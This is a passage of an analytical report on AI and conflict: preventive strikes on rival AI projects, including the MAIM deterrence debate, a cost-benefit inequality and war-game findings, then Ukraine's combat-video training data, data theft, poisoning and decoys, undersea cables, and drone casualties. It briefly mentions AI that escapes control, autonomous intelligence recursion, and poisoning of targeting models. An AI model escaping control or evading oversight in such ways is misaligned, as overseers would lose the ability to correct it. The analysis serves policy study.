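The Sberbank strike is the best candidate for an attack meant to stop AI development, because the building provided no services yet and Ukraine could destroy only future computing power there. Sberbank said that its operations continued as normal. But delaying a machine planned for 2027 would do little to help Ukrainian soldiers in 2026. Retaliation against Russia's biggest bank is enough to explain the strike, and Zelensky gave that kind of reason for the strikes on Yandex.

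## Attacking a rival's AI project before it succeeds

No state is publicly known to have attacked another to stop an AI project. A state that did so would fear that its rival was about to build something nobody could later resist. Most writers on the subject have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Others worry about the stage before it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most such tasks. Experts disagree about whether either would let one country dominate the rest, but a government might attack merely because it believed so.

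### When a preventive attack pays

Suppose state A leads in AI and state B expects A to become unbeatable within two years. A could promise to leave B alone and share the benefits. But once A was dominant, nobody could hold it to the promise, and B would have to trust A's future governments as well as its present one. This is an extreme form of the bargaining model's commitment problem, because B might never get a second chance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war particularly plausible when a state can't credibly promise in advance not to use AGI to dominate its rival.

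A simple inequality captures B's choice. Let q be the chance that A's project brings dominance, and L the loss B would then suffer. If B does nothing, it loses q × L on average. A strike that removes a share e of the danger saves B e × q × L. It also has an expected cost C, which includes whatever A does in return. B gains by attacking if

e × q × L > C

With invented values of q = 0.2, L = 100 and C = 10, B loses 20 on average if it does nothing. A strike that removes 30 percent of the danger reduces that loss by only 6, which is less than C, so B doesn't attack, but it does if the strike removes 80 percent and reduces the loss by 16. At these values, a strike has to remove at least half the danger to be worthwhile.

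Waiting for better evidence can reduce the benefit of a strike. Suppose that a year later B has much better evidence and q has risen to 0.6, but A has copied its model to many sites, so a strike would remove only 20 percent of the danger. The strike would now save 12, and B's net gain would be 2 instead of 6. B would have gained more by attacking earlier, when its evidence was weaker and the threat was more likely to be unreal.

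The inequality leaves out B's other options. B could steal A's model, speed up its own project or negotiate, and an attack has to be a better choice than all of these as well as doing nothing.

There are also good reasons to think q is small. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. States can keep the computers that control their nuclear weapons off outside networks, and an attacker would have to disable nearly every weapon before the owner noticed. A rival that stays close behind is also hard to dominate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States, with no sudden jump between 2022 and 2025.

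*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* compares three scenarios for preventive attack and finds the probability of war low in all of them. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. This is the opposite of the usual account, in which the country that is behind attacks the leader. A state that already has AGI may be more willing to attack because it no longer has to guess what the technology can do, and may expect its new weapons to reduce its losses in a war.

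### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), any state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so states would hold back.

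Rivals would escalate in steps, beginning with espionage to find out what the project could do and perhaps to steal from it. Next, hackers or insiders would spoil a training run without revealing who did it. If that failed, rivals could openly launch cyberattacks on the power stations or cooling systems that a data centre needs, and then bomb the data centre. Each step is also a warning that worse may follow. Clancy and Naugle suggest a quieter method, in which a state spreads propaganda to strengthen local opposition to a rival's data centres and the power and water projects that serve them.

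The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would wreck a rival's AI project before anyone had used it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say MAIM is closer to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

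MAIM can deter a state only if rivals can spot its dangerous project in time and disrupt it, and the state believes they would. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to discuss which projects they would find intolerable, build data centres away from cities, and eventually allow inspections. They also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible. This is the oddest part of the plan, since a country would have to leave its most valuable technology exposed to its main rival.

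Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper doesn't make clear whether it predicts or recommends this behavior by states. If states will sabotage each other anyway, agreeing on rules may limit the damage. But if they otherwise wouldn't, a doctrine that makes sabotage respectable could create the danger it is meant to manage.

### What would count as going too far

A missile launch is an unmistakable trigger for nuclear retaliation, but Wildeford and Delaney see no equivalent in AI. If the United States moves towards superintelligence in small steps, China can find a reason to tolerate each one and may never reach a point where war looks justified.

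Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a usable threshold, which they call an intelligence recursion. In it, AI systems do AI research entirely on their own, and each generation designs the next. They add that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

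The comparison with a power grid is limited because everyone notices when a grid goes down, while a company can gradually hand its research over to machines, and outsiders can't easily tell whether people still direct the work. The grid's survival is also poor evidence that vague threats work, because rivals may have had no reason to attack it in peacetime.

David Abecassis, another critic, worries that a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. Even if they are right, a government that thinks Abecassis might be right has a reason to attack before the recursion begins. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that MAIM requires a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. An earlier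 threshold gives rivals more time to act but also catches more harmless projects.

### Whether rivals can see the project

A state could train its model underground or spread the work over many ordinary data centres. Wildeford and Delaney expect advances in distributed computing to make spreading the work easier. Jason Ross Arnold discusses the wider problem of observing a rival's AI project in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

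Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects use hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too big and hot to move underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state to steal their information. Both claims are plausible for today's projects, but the first only helps a rival find the building. From outside, a data centre that answers customers' questions looks much like one that is designing a new model. To tell the difference, a rival needs a spy or a hacker inside the company. MAIM therefore works best if security at AI companies stays weak, and the companies have strong commercial reasons to improve it.

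Poor visibility can also lead a state to attack a project that was never dangerous. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn of premature attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM. Their reply is incomplete because, although bad intelligence would exist without MAIM, a state that had already prepared its cyberattacks and announced when it would use them could act on that intelligence more quickly.

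### What survives a strike

The owner of a trained model can keep copies in other buildings or countries, and the researchers would still have their notes and remember their methods. Wildeford and Delaney add that the owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre or continue training elsewhere, though a company under export controls, like Yandex after Ukraine's strikes, can't legally replace the AI chips it loses.

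Hendrycks and Khoja don't directly address gains that outlast the hardware. Their best indirect answer is that chip supply chains are fragile enough for powerful states to block them for months or years. They also claim only that MAIM would provide a few years to set up a system of inspections.

A copied model, however, can't do research until it runs on chips, and a recursion of that kind would need a huge number of them. So a strike could still slow a project after the model had been copied, if the attacker destroyed enough chips and kept the owner from getting more.

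Theft might be a better option for a rival than bombing. It kills nobody, the victim may not notice, and it directly narrows the gap between the two countries. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a project won't give its owner much of a lead if rivals can steal from it, but that they have more reason to attack it if they can't. Better computer security could therefore make a military strike more likely.

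### What strikes on nuclear programmes delayed

Past attacks on nuclear programmes are the best available evidence for e, the share of the danger that a strike removes. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would make plutonium for bombs. Iraq never rebuilt it, but Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into secretly enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Iraq still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and inspectors dismantled the programme. Because the raid ended the reactor route but probably sped up enrichment, nobody can say how many years, if any, it delayed an Iraqi bomb.

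Stuxnet was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 machines around the start of 2010. American officials told the New York Times that the operation had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in a 2013 article, *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, because Iran's output of enriched uranium rose while the worm should have been reducing it. The true delay was probably much shorter than the officials claimed.

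On 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and American bombers attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the attacks had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but in July the Pentagon publicly claimed one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months, and his inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly weapons grade. The United States and Israel were bombing Iran again eight months after the June attacks.

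Some attacks have worked better. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007 and Syria didn't rebuild it, though the civil war that began in 2011 would have made that difficult anyway. Together, these cases suggest that an attack causes a delay of months to a few years when the target keeps its experts and its determination. They also show that e can be negative, since an attack may convince a hesitant government that it needs the weapon after all.

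A short delay might matter more in AI than it did in these cases. If two countries are six months apart, a strike that sets the leader back a year puts the other country ahead. But the former leader would then have the same reason to attack that its rival had, and the two could go on destroying each other's data centres for years.

### The danger of nuclear war

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, which made them less dangerous to attack. China in the early 1960s is a closer precedent for a fight between great powers. American officials considered attacking its nuclear sites and hoped for Soviet cooperation, but in September 1964 they decided against an unprovoked strike, even though China couldn't yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb a month later.

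An attack on an American data centre would be far riskier. Wildeford and Delaney point to the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear posture review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on American soil would be an even greater provocation. They think China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case a Chinese threat to sabotage the project wouldn't be credible.

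Under the inequality, a difference of one percentage point in the risk of nuclear war can reverse the decision to attack, and no government could estimate that risk so precisely. In the invented example, a strike removes 80 percent of the danger and so reduces the expected harm by 16. Suppose the strike itself does harm of 2, and a nuclear war would do harm of 500, five times as much as being dominated. If the chance of nuclear war is 2 percent, C is 12 and the attack is still worthwhile. At 3 percent, C is 17 and it isn't.

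Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the attacker would start with mild sabotage. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression, so opposing it is self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view as they grasp what superintelligence means, much as governments came to accept mutual assured destruction. That may happen, but building data centres is an ordinary commercial activity today, and a government whose data centre had just been bombed would probably not accept that it was the aggressor.

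Another problem, according to Rehman and colleagues, is that a country that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. If a government thinks sabotage will fail one time in four, and values success at ten times the cost of the project, trying is still a good bet. Nuclear deterrence is stronger because it threatens the attacker's cities, which the attacker can keep by not attacking.

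In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to protect its data centres with money it could have spent on research. It might also avoid the riskiest methods if they were the most likely to provoke sabotage. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know how determined it was. These benefits are real, but they would slow and expose a race rather than deter it.

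### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans draw the opposite lesson and want the United States to reach superintelligence first. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman argue that this plan is self-defeating. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If they are right, China and Russia will see an American project as a threat to their survival and may attack it, gambling that a limited strike with cyberattacks or conventional weapons wouldn't lead to a nuclear war.

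They consider three ways in which the United States could race without provoking an attack:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- It might keep the project secret. The electricity, buildings, chips and researchers would probably give it away, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
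- Its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. That requires a very close race, in which nobody has time to make the technology safe.

American rhetoric makes the problem worse. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to make China collapse as the Soviet Union did.

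They model the choice as a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, two states that hold back get 10 each, and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each state therefore prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. It needs only a little trust, because under these payoffs holding back is better whenever the chance that the other side also holds back is more than one in nine.

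That encouraging result depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need more than an even chance that its rival was holding back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of racing believe this is the situation, and a study described in a RAND newsletter finds that the race to AGI could take that form. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the model to shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a state would gain by winning alone, which game theory can't settle.

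The trap applies only to people who accept its first assumption. If AI gives armies a gradual advantage that others can copy, rivals have much less reason to attack and less reason to race. Holding back also carries risks. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance of disaster if it leaves its development to China. A government that cared only about its own survival would build it. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement that each side can verify, which would need much of the same access to data centres that MAIM does.

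### War games about AI races

Players in war games sometimes attack their rivals. The best-documented game is Intelligence Rising, in which teams act as governments and AI companies. They take turns choosing policies and research priorities, and facilitators decide the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, covers 43 sessions held over four years. According to Katzke and Futerman, states that were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game's facilitators suggest that such states feel justified because no treaty protects their independence once a rival has transformative AI. Players also negotiated international agreements, but these were often fragile.

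This shows that people who accept the premise can choose war without anyone telling them to, but not how likely the premise is. The rules make AI immensely powerful within a few turns, so high values of q and L are built into the game, and the players face no risk of dying in a nuclear exchange. The findings also draw on what facilitators noticed, and "regularly" is not a rate that can be applied to real governments.

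RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a calmer exercise, called Two Moonshots, about how the United States should respond to a Chinese crash programme for AGI. In the second turn, an American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for support. Participants concentrated on whether such claims were true and on building enough government expertise to check them. The two exercises addressed different questions, so they don't contradict each other. Two Moonshots suggests that officials in a real crisis might spend the first weeks arguing about whether anyone had built AGI.

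### What governments and their advisers say

Governments talk publicly about winning the race, and the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls victory "imperative". No government appears to have adopted MAIM as policy or threatened to bomb a rival's data centres to keep it from reaching AGI. Secret plans may exist, since defence ministries prepare even for unlikely wars.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank with close ties to the defence establishment, considers what the United States should do if China were about to reach AGI first. Its author, Jacob Stokes, who served in the Obama administration, wants the government to study the feasibility of diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, including strikes before China succeeds. At an event in September, he said agencies should work out what intelligence they would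 need to justify such measures. He also suggested stealing the technology, though he noted that American spies haven't been organised for that kind of work for decades.

Stokes asked the government to examine strikes as an option and to weigh the risk of a general war, but press coverage made the proposal sound more definite. A typical example is the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, still called striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". The United States leads China by some months, but Stokes is considering a surprise breakthrough that lets China reach AGI first or come close to it. A strike would then aim to stop a rival from getting AGI. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the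 Race for Advanced AI* finds this kind of attack less likely than one by a state protecting its own monopoly.

Other proposals aim to make an attack unnecessary. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States protect its AI industry and prepare defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI produces. This reduces L, the loss from falling behind, so a country has less reason to attack even if it can neither stop nor trust its rival. But nobody knows what weapons to defend against, and a decisive advantage would by definition defeat the defences. Protecting the AI industry also makes sabotage harder, which Hendrycks and his co-authors would count as a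 step towards conflict.

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident in a data centre for sabotage. The two governments would still have to decide which AI projects they could not tolerate, and neither has publicly said which those are.

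## Contests over battlefield data

A spy can steal a rival's finished AI model, but a model that recognises targets soon needs retraining on new examples. The best examples are recordings of real fighting, and few armies have many. Ukraine has collected such recordings since 2022 and now lets allies train models on them in exchange for better software.

### How combat video becomes a targeting model

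Annotators take single images, called frames, from a drone's video and draw a labeled box around every tank, gun or soldier. Developers set aside some of these frames for testing and train a model on the rest until its boxes and labels closely match the annotators'. The model can then find tanks in frames it has never processed.

УНІАН's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of New York Times reporting, describes how developers use this data to train targeting models for drones. They choose what the drone should destroy and gather thousands or tens of thousands of images of it, such as tanks in winter or trucks at night. They test the model by counting false alarms and missed targets. If it does well, they load it into the drone's fire-control computer, where a soldier can select "tanks" from a menu before launch.

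The head of one company told the newspaper that fewer than 5 percent of its model's signals were false during training. That share could be much higher in combat, because most of what a drone films contains no target. Suppose a model detects the tank in 95 percent of frames that contain one, and wrongly reports a tank in 5 percent of frames that don't. If only 100 frames in 10,000 contain a tank, the model will report 95 real tanks and 495 false ones.

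The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that its system detects 70 percent of enemy targets. The system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry gives no false alarm rate alongside the detection figure, so the figure is hard to judge.

### Why the model gets worse

A model learns whatever distinguishes tanks in its training images, which may be the outline of a turret or the shadow beside it. Russian crews have welded so much metal sheeting and netting over some tanks that they look more like sheds, and a model trained on bare tanks will miss some of these. Russian infantry also began attacking on motorcycles, which a model trained to find armoured vehicles would not detect.

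The remedy is to film the new vehicles, label the footage and retrain the system. An expert quoted by УНІАН says Russian tricks against AI-guided drones can work for a while, until the systems learn. But the new vehicles have to appear in combat before anyone can film them, so the army doing the fighting gets the footage first.

Footage of drones goes out of date faster than footage of tanks. Drone designs in Ukraine change every six weeks, according to C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact*, while a tank stays in service for decades. Old drone footage still has some value, because developers can take a model trained on it and adjust it with a much smaller set of new frames.

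### Ukraine's archive and who may use it

In January 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's new defence minister, called the country's battlefield data one of its "cards" in negotiations, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. On 12 March he opened the data to allies. By June the archive held more than two million hours of drone video and was growing by over five terabytes a day, according to Ritters's *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (2026).

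Only a small fraction of that is ready for training. The ministry's platform, Avengers Labs, has about 5 million labelled frames, most of them from the Delta battlefield map. Some press reports wrongly say 5 million videos. At 30 frames a second, 5 million frames would make about 46 hours of continuous video. Nobody would label every frame, since neighbouring ones are almost identical, but the gap between footage and labelled frames suggests that labelling limits the supply of training data more than filming does.

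Ritters writes that allies get "direct access" to the footage, but the ministry's terms are stricter. Developers work inside a closed computer system and can't download the images. According to Ukraina.ru, a Russian state news site hostile to the project, they bring their own model design, train it there and leave with the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Applicants must not be under sanctions or have Russian owners, managers or businesses. Access is free, but companies must license any software they develop to the Ukrainian army.

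About 30 Ukrainian companies use Avengers Labs. More than 100 use another platform, Brave1 Dataroom, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Brave1 Dataroom runs on Palantir's software, and its first data were images of Shahed drones and other aerial targets for training interceptor drones.

Britain became the first foreign partner of Avengers Labs. Under the agreement of 24 August, Britain promised Ukraine help from British universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. One pilot project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables around British bases into sensors for detecting spies and protesters.

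Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that in September London invited up to a dozen companies to apply. Denmark joined on 18 November. Germany and Norway have agreed on access to Delta itself, according to *Україна представила свій бойовий технологічний досвід на NATO Edge 26* (Інше ТВ, 2026).

Ukraine removes identifying details and delays releasing the data to avoid endangering soldiers still in the field. Livingstone doesn't say how long the delay is. If it lasts months, British models of enemy drones could be several designs out of date before training begins.

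### What Russia, China and the United States have

Russia has filmed the same war from the other side, so its archive may be of similar size, but it hasn't published a figure. In October 2026 its defence ministry announced a service that lets drone makers train models on combat video, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik. More than 40 organisations had joined. CNews adds that the service checks developers' work against a standard set of labels. Consistent labels matter because a model can't learn properly if one annotator marks a vehicle as a tank and another marks the same type as artillery.

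The Russian archive shows Ukrainian forces, including their Western tanks and armoured vehicles. That would make it especially useful to China, which might one day face similar equipment. According to УНІАН, it is unknown whether Moscow shares the archive with China, Iran or North Korea.

China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. It can film exercises and generate artificial images, but soldiers on exercise don't hide as if their lives depended on it. Even a very large Chinese dataset would probably lack the burnt vehicles, improvised armour and desperate attempts to evade attack that appear throughout Ukraine's.

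The United States has decades of drone video from Iraq and Afghanistan, and the war with Iran is adding more. Much of it shows deserts, and very little shows large armies fighting under constant drone attack. An American company, Enabled Intelligence, fills part of this gap with half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026). That is about a quarter the size of the archive Ritters describes.

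### Stealing and withholding data

A thief can copy data and leave the original in place, which is not possible with territory or oil. A state that wants a rival's archive therefore has no reason to conquer the building that holds it. Conquest might not work anyway, since the owner can keep the archive abroad. Avengers Labs, for example, runs on a cloud service outside Ukraine.

In 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used $26 software to intercept live video from American Predator drones. They could do this because the video link wasn't encrypted. The Americans still had their video, and they discovered the theft only when they found copies on captured laptops. North Korea's 2016 theft of files from South Korea's military data centre was much larger.

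Militaries can also use captured equipment to reach an enemy's data. In August 2023 Ukraine's security service said it had stopped Russian hackers who used tablets captured at the front to try to get into the army's planning systems. Captured drones can reveal even more. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian V2U attack drone that used an Nvidia processor to find targets. It published details of the parts it had found, but there is no public evidence that it recovered a working AI model.

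Ukraine's closed platform has a weakness. The footage stays on the platform, but drones carry the trained model's weights over enemy territory and may crash there without exploding. Encryption makes the weights harder to extract. If Russian engineers extracted them anyway, they could test camouflage patterns on the copied model until it stopped recognising their tanks. Ukraine would still have its archive of footage, but its model would be much less useful.

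The owner of battlefield data can also refuse to share it. In March 2025 the United States stopped giving Ukraine intelligence for about a week, after a quarrel between the two presidents, and the satellite company Maxar cut off Ukrainian users of an American government imagery service. The United States resumed sharing once Ukraine had accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Fedorov's "cards" give Ukraine the same kind of leverage, though it needs its allies too much to withhold the data for long.

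### Destroying and falsifying data

In April 2024, Ukrainian hackers linked to the group Blackjack and the country's security service attacked OwenCloud, a Russian data centre. According to War on the Rocks, which cites the Kyiv Independent, they destroyed 300 terabytes of data and disrupted aerospace, energy and telecommunications companies as well as the Russian military. The attack followed one on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. The 300-terabyte figure is hard to check, and the amount of data destroyed matters less than whether the owners had backups.

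Ukraine's archive gains 300 terabytes of new footage in about 60 days. Losing the labels would do more harm than losing footage, because people spent years making them. But labelled frames take up much less space than raw video, so an owner can keep copies in several countries at little cost. Attacks to destroy data work best when the data is stored in only one place, as some of Amazon's Gulf customers found after the Iranian strikes.

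A military can feed its enemy false data without access to the enemy's computers. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers, which Russian forces mistook for real ones in drone footage. Ukrainian officials said the decoys drew at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks.

Decoys can also corrupt the data used to train later models. If Russian annotators label the wooden launchers as real, a model trained on those frames will learn to attack decoys. An enemy could corrupt training data deliberately, which computer scientists call data poisoning, but there is no publicly confirmed case of this being done to a military targeting model. An army can reduce the danger by checking frames against later evidence, such as whether the target's ammunition exploded when hit.

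Faked combat video already exists. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine* identified AI-altered or suspected AI footage featuring at least 10 Russian regiments and brigades. A pro-war blogger used such clips to claim that one brigade had captured seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line. The institute doesn't think the practice is widespread. These fakes appear to be propaganda aimed at people, but anyone who collects video from social media to train AI models could pick them up by accident.

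### Suspected sabotage of undersea cables

Most data that crosses an ocean travels through fibre-optic cables on the seabed. Cutting a cable can separate a headquarters from its servers, though it doesn't erase the data. Islands are the most exposed because their other links carry far less traffic. After an earthquake broke many of Taiwan's cables in 2006, repairs took 49 days, according to War on the Rocks.

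Several recent breaks in undersea cables have looked like sabotage, but investigators have rarely proved it. Ships sometimes drag their anchors by accident, and accidental damage looks much the same as deliberate damage.

- In January 2025 Sweden seized a cargo ship, the Vezhen, after a cable to Latvia broke. Prosecutors soon concluded that bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship were to blame, and released it.
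- Finland prosecuted officers of the Eagle S, a tanker suspected of cutting a power cable and four data cables on Christmas Day 2024. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction.
- Taiwan detained the Hong Tai 58 after damage to a cable to the Penghu islands in February 2025. In June a court sentenced the ship's Chinese captain to three years in prison for damaging it deliberately.

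The Taiwanese case proves that a captain meant to break a cable, but not that Beijing told him to. So many breaks have happened near rivals of Russia and China that suspecting the two countries is reasonable, but the number of breaks is much weaker evidence than a government would want before using force.

A state that wants the data carried by a cable has a reason to leave the cable intact. In the 1970s American submarines attached recorders to a Soviet naval cable in the Sea of Okhotsk and collected the tapes for years. The operation ended after Ronald Pelton, a former American intelligence employee, sold the secret to Moscow.

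### Whether data could cause a war

Battlefield data differs from the prize in Fearon's bargaining model, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because both sides can hold the same archive. A state that wants the data can buy it, trade for it or steal it, with far smaller losses than an invasion would bring. The owner does lose an advantage when a rival gets a copy, but invading the rival wouldn't get the copy back.

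An army without combat data might instead collect it by joining a war already under way. Hermann Göring testified at Nuremberg that he had urged Hitler to intervene in the Spanish Civil War partly to test Germany's young air force. North Korean troops who fought for Russia from 2024 learned how drones are changing combat, though their government also wanted money and technology.

Attacks on data could also start a war by mistake. If Taiwan lost several undersea cables during a Chinese exercise, its government might think an invasion was beginning. It couldn't quickly rule one out, because it would have lost some of its information along with the cables. The dispute over Taiwan would be the cause of the war, and the severed cables would affect only when the fighting started.

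## Fighting an enemy's drones and ground robots

Soldiers in Ukraine already fight machines every day, although other soldiers steer most of them from a distance. In The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian named Meskov describes running into a building to escape a Russian first-person-view (FPV) drone. It followed him inside, bounced off his helmet and exploded beside his leg, shattering his knee. A ground robot later carried him out for treatment.

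### How many casualties drones cause

Drones' share of casualties in the Ukraine war rose from under 10 percent to 80 percent in four years, according to a Reuters report summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Tanks hide, evacuations take days, and drones cause 80% of casualties* (2026). Latvian intelligence put the share at 70 to 80 percent on both sides in January 2026, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026).

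Ukraine's own figures are at the lower end of that range. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) gives 46,230 Russian casualties for September, about 71 percent of them (32,739) from drones. The defence ministry later raised the year's total from drones to more than 320,000 killed or badly wounded, according to LB.ua's *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року* (2026). That is also about 71 percent of the 449,404 Russian casualties of all kinds that Ukraine counts up to the end of November.

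UA.News' *New Record* (2026) reports a much lower share for November, 20,025 of 68,104 casualties, but that share covers only Ukraine's separate drone branch, and ordinary brigades have their own drone pilots.

Nobody can independently verify these numbers, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026), and Russia publishes no full count. The counting method probably overstates drones' share, because a drone films its own attack, while an artillery crew often never learns whom its shell hit. Ukrainian units also earn points for each verified hit and exchange them for more equipment, which encourages them to submit every video. NATO sources cited in Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* agree that drones cause most wounds, though they may rely partly on Ukrainian data. That claim is safe, but the 80 percent figure may be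 too high.

Russian military bloggers estimate that soldiers survive an average of 20 to 35 minutes once they reach certain parts of the front, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*. That can't be true of the whole front, since Ukraine claims about 2,270 Russian casualties a day in November, out of a force of several hundred thousand.

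Drones can now hit almost anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the front, so both armies keep their tanks back. Latvian intelligence concluded that drones speed up small engagements but make a large breakthrough less likely.

### The position that Ukraine said machines captured

On 13 April 2026, Zelensky told Ukraine's arms makers that ground robots and drones had taken an enemy position by themselves for the first time in the war. He said the Russians had surrendered and Ukraine had used no infantry and lost nobody. His speech, *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace* (President of Ukraine, 2026), does not identify the place or date of the operation or the unit involved.

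Nobody outside the Ukrainian government is known to have confirmed the claim. According to The Debrief's *Ukraine Says It Captured a Russian Position Using Only Unmanned Systems*, it is unclear whether earlier attacks had weakened the position, or what "captured" meant in practice. The Decoder lists seven robot models that it says took part in the assault, but in the speech Zelensky credited those models with the 22,000 missions of the previous three months and didn't say which ones took part in the assault.

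404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests that he may have meant the Khartiia Brigade's attack near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024, though 404 Media seems to place it a year later. About 50 aerial drones accompanied the ground robots. Russian FPV drones dived at the robots, and one robot fired back with a machine gun.

But Khartiia's attack does not fit Zelensky's speech well. The brigade said its soldiers found Russian corpses when they went in to secure the position, and the Wall Street Journal did not mention a surrender in its report on the attack. Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands the US Army's 1st Armored Division, wrote that Ukrainian soldiers had to move in "very quickly" to hold the ground. Robots had already cleared a position in 2024, so if Zelensky was describing a different attack, it was new because the defenders surrendered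 before any infantry arrived.

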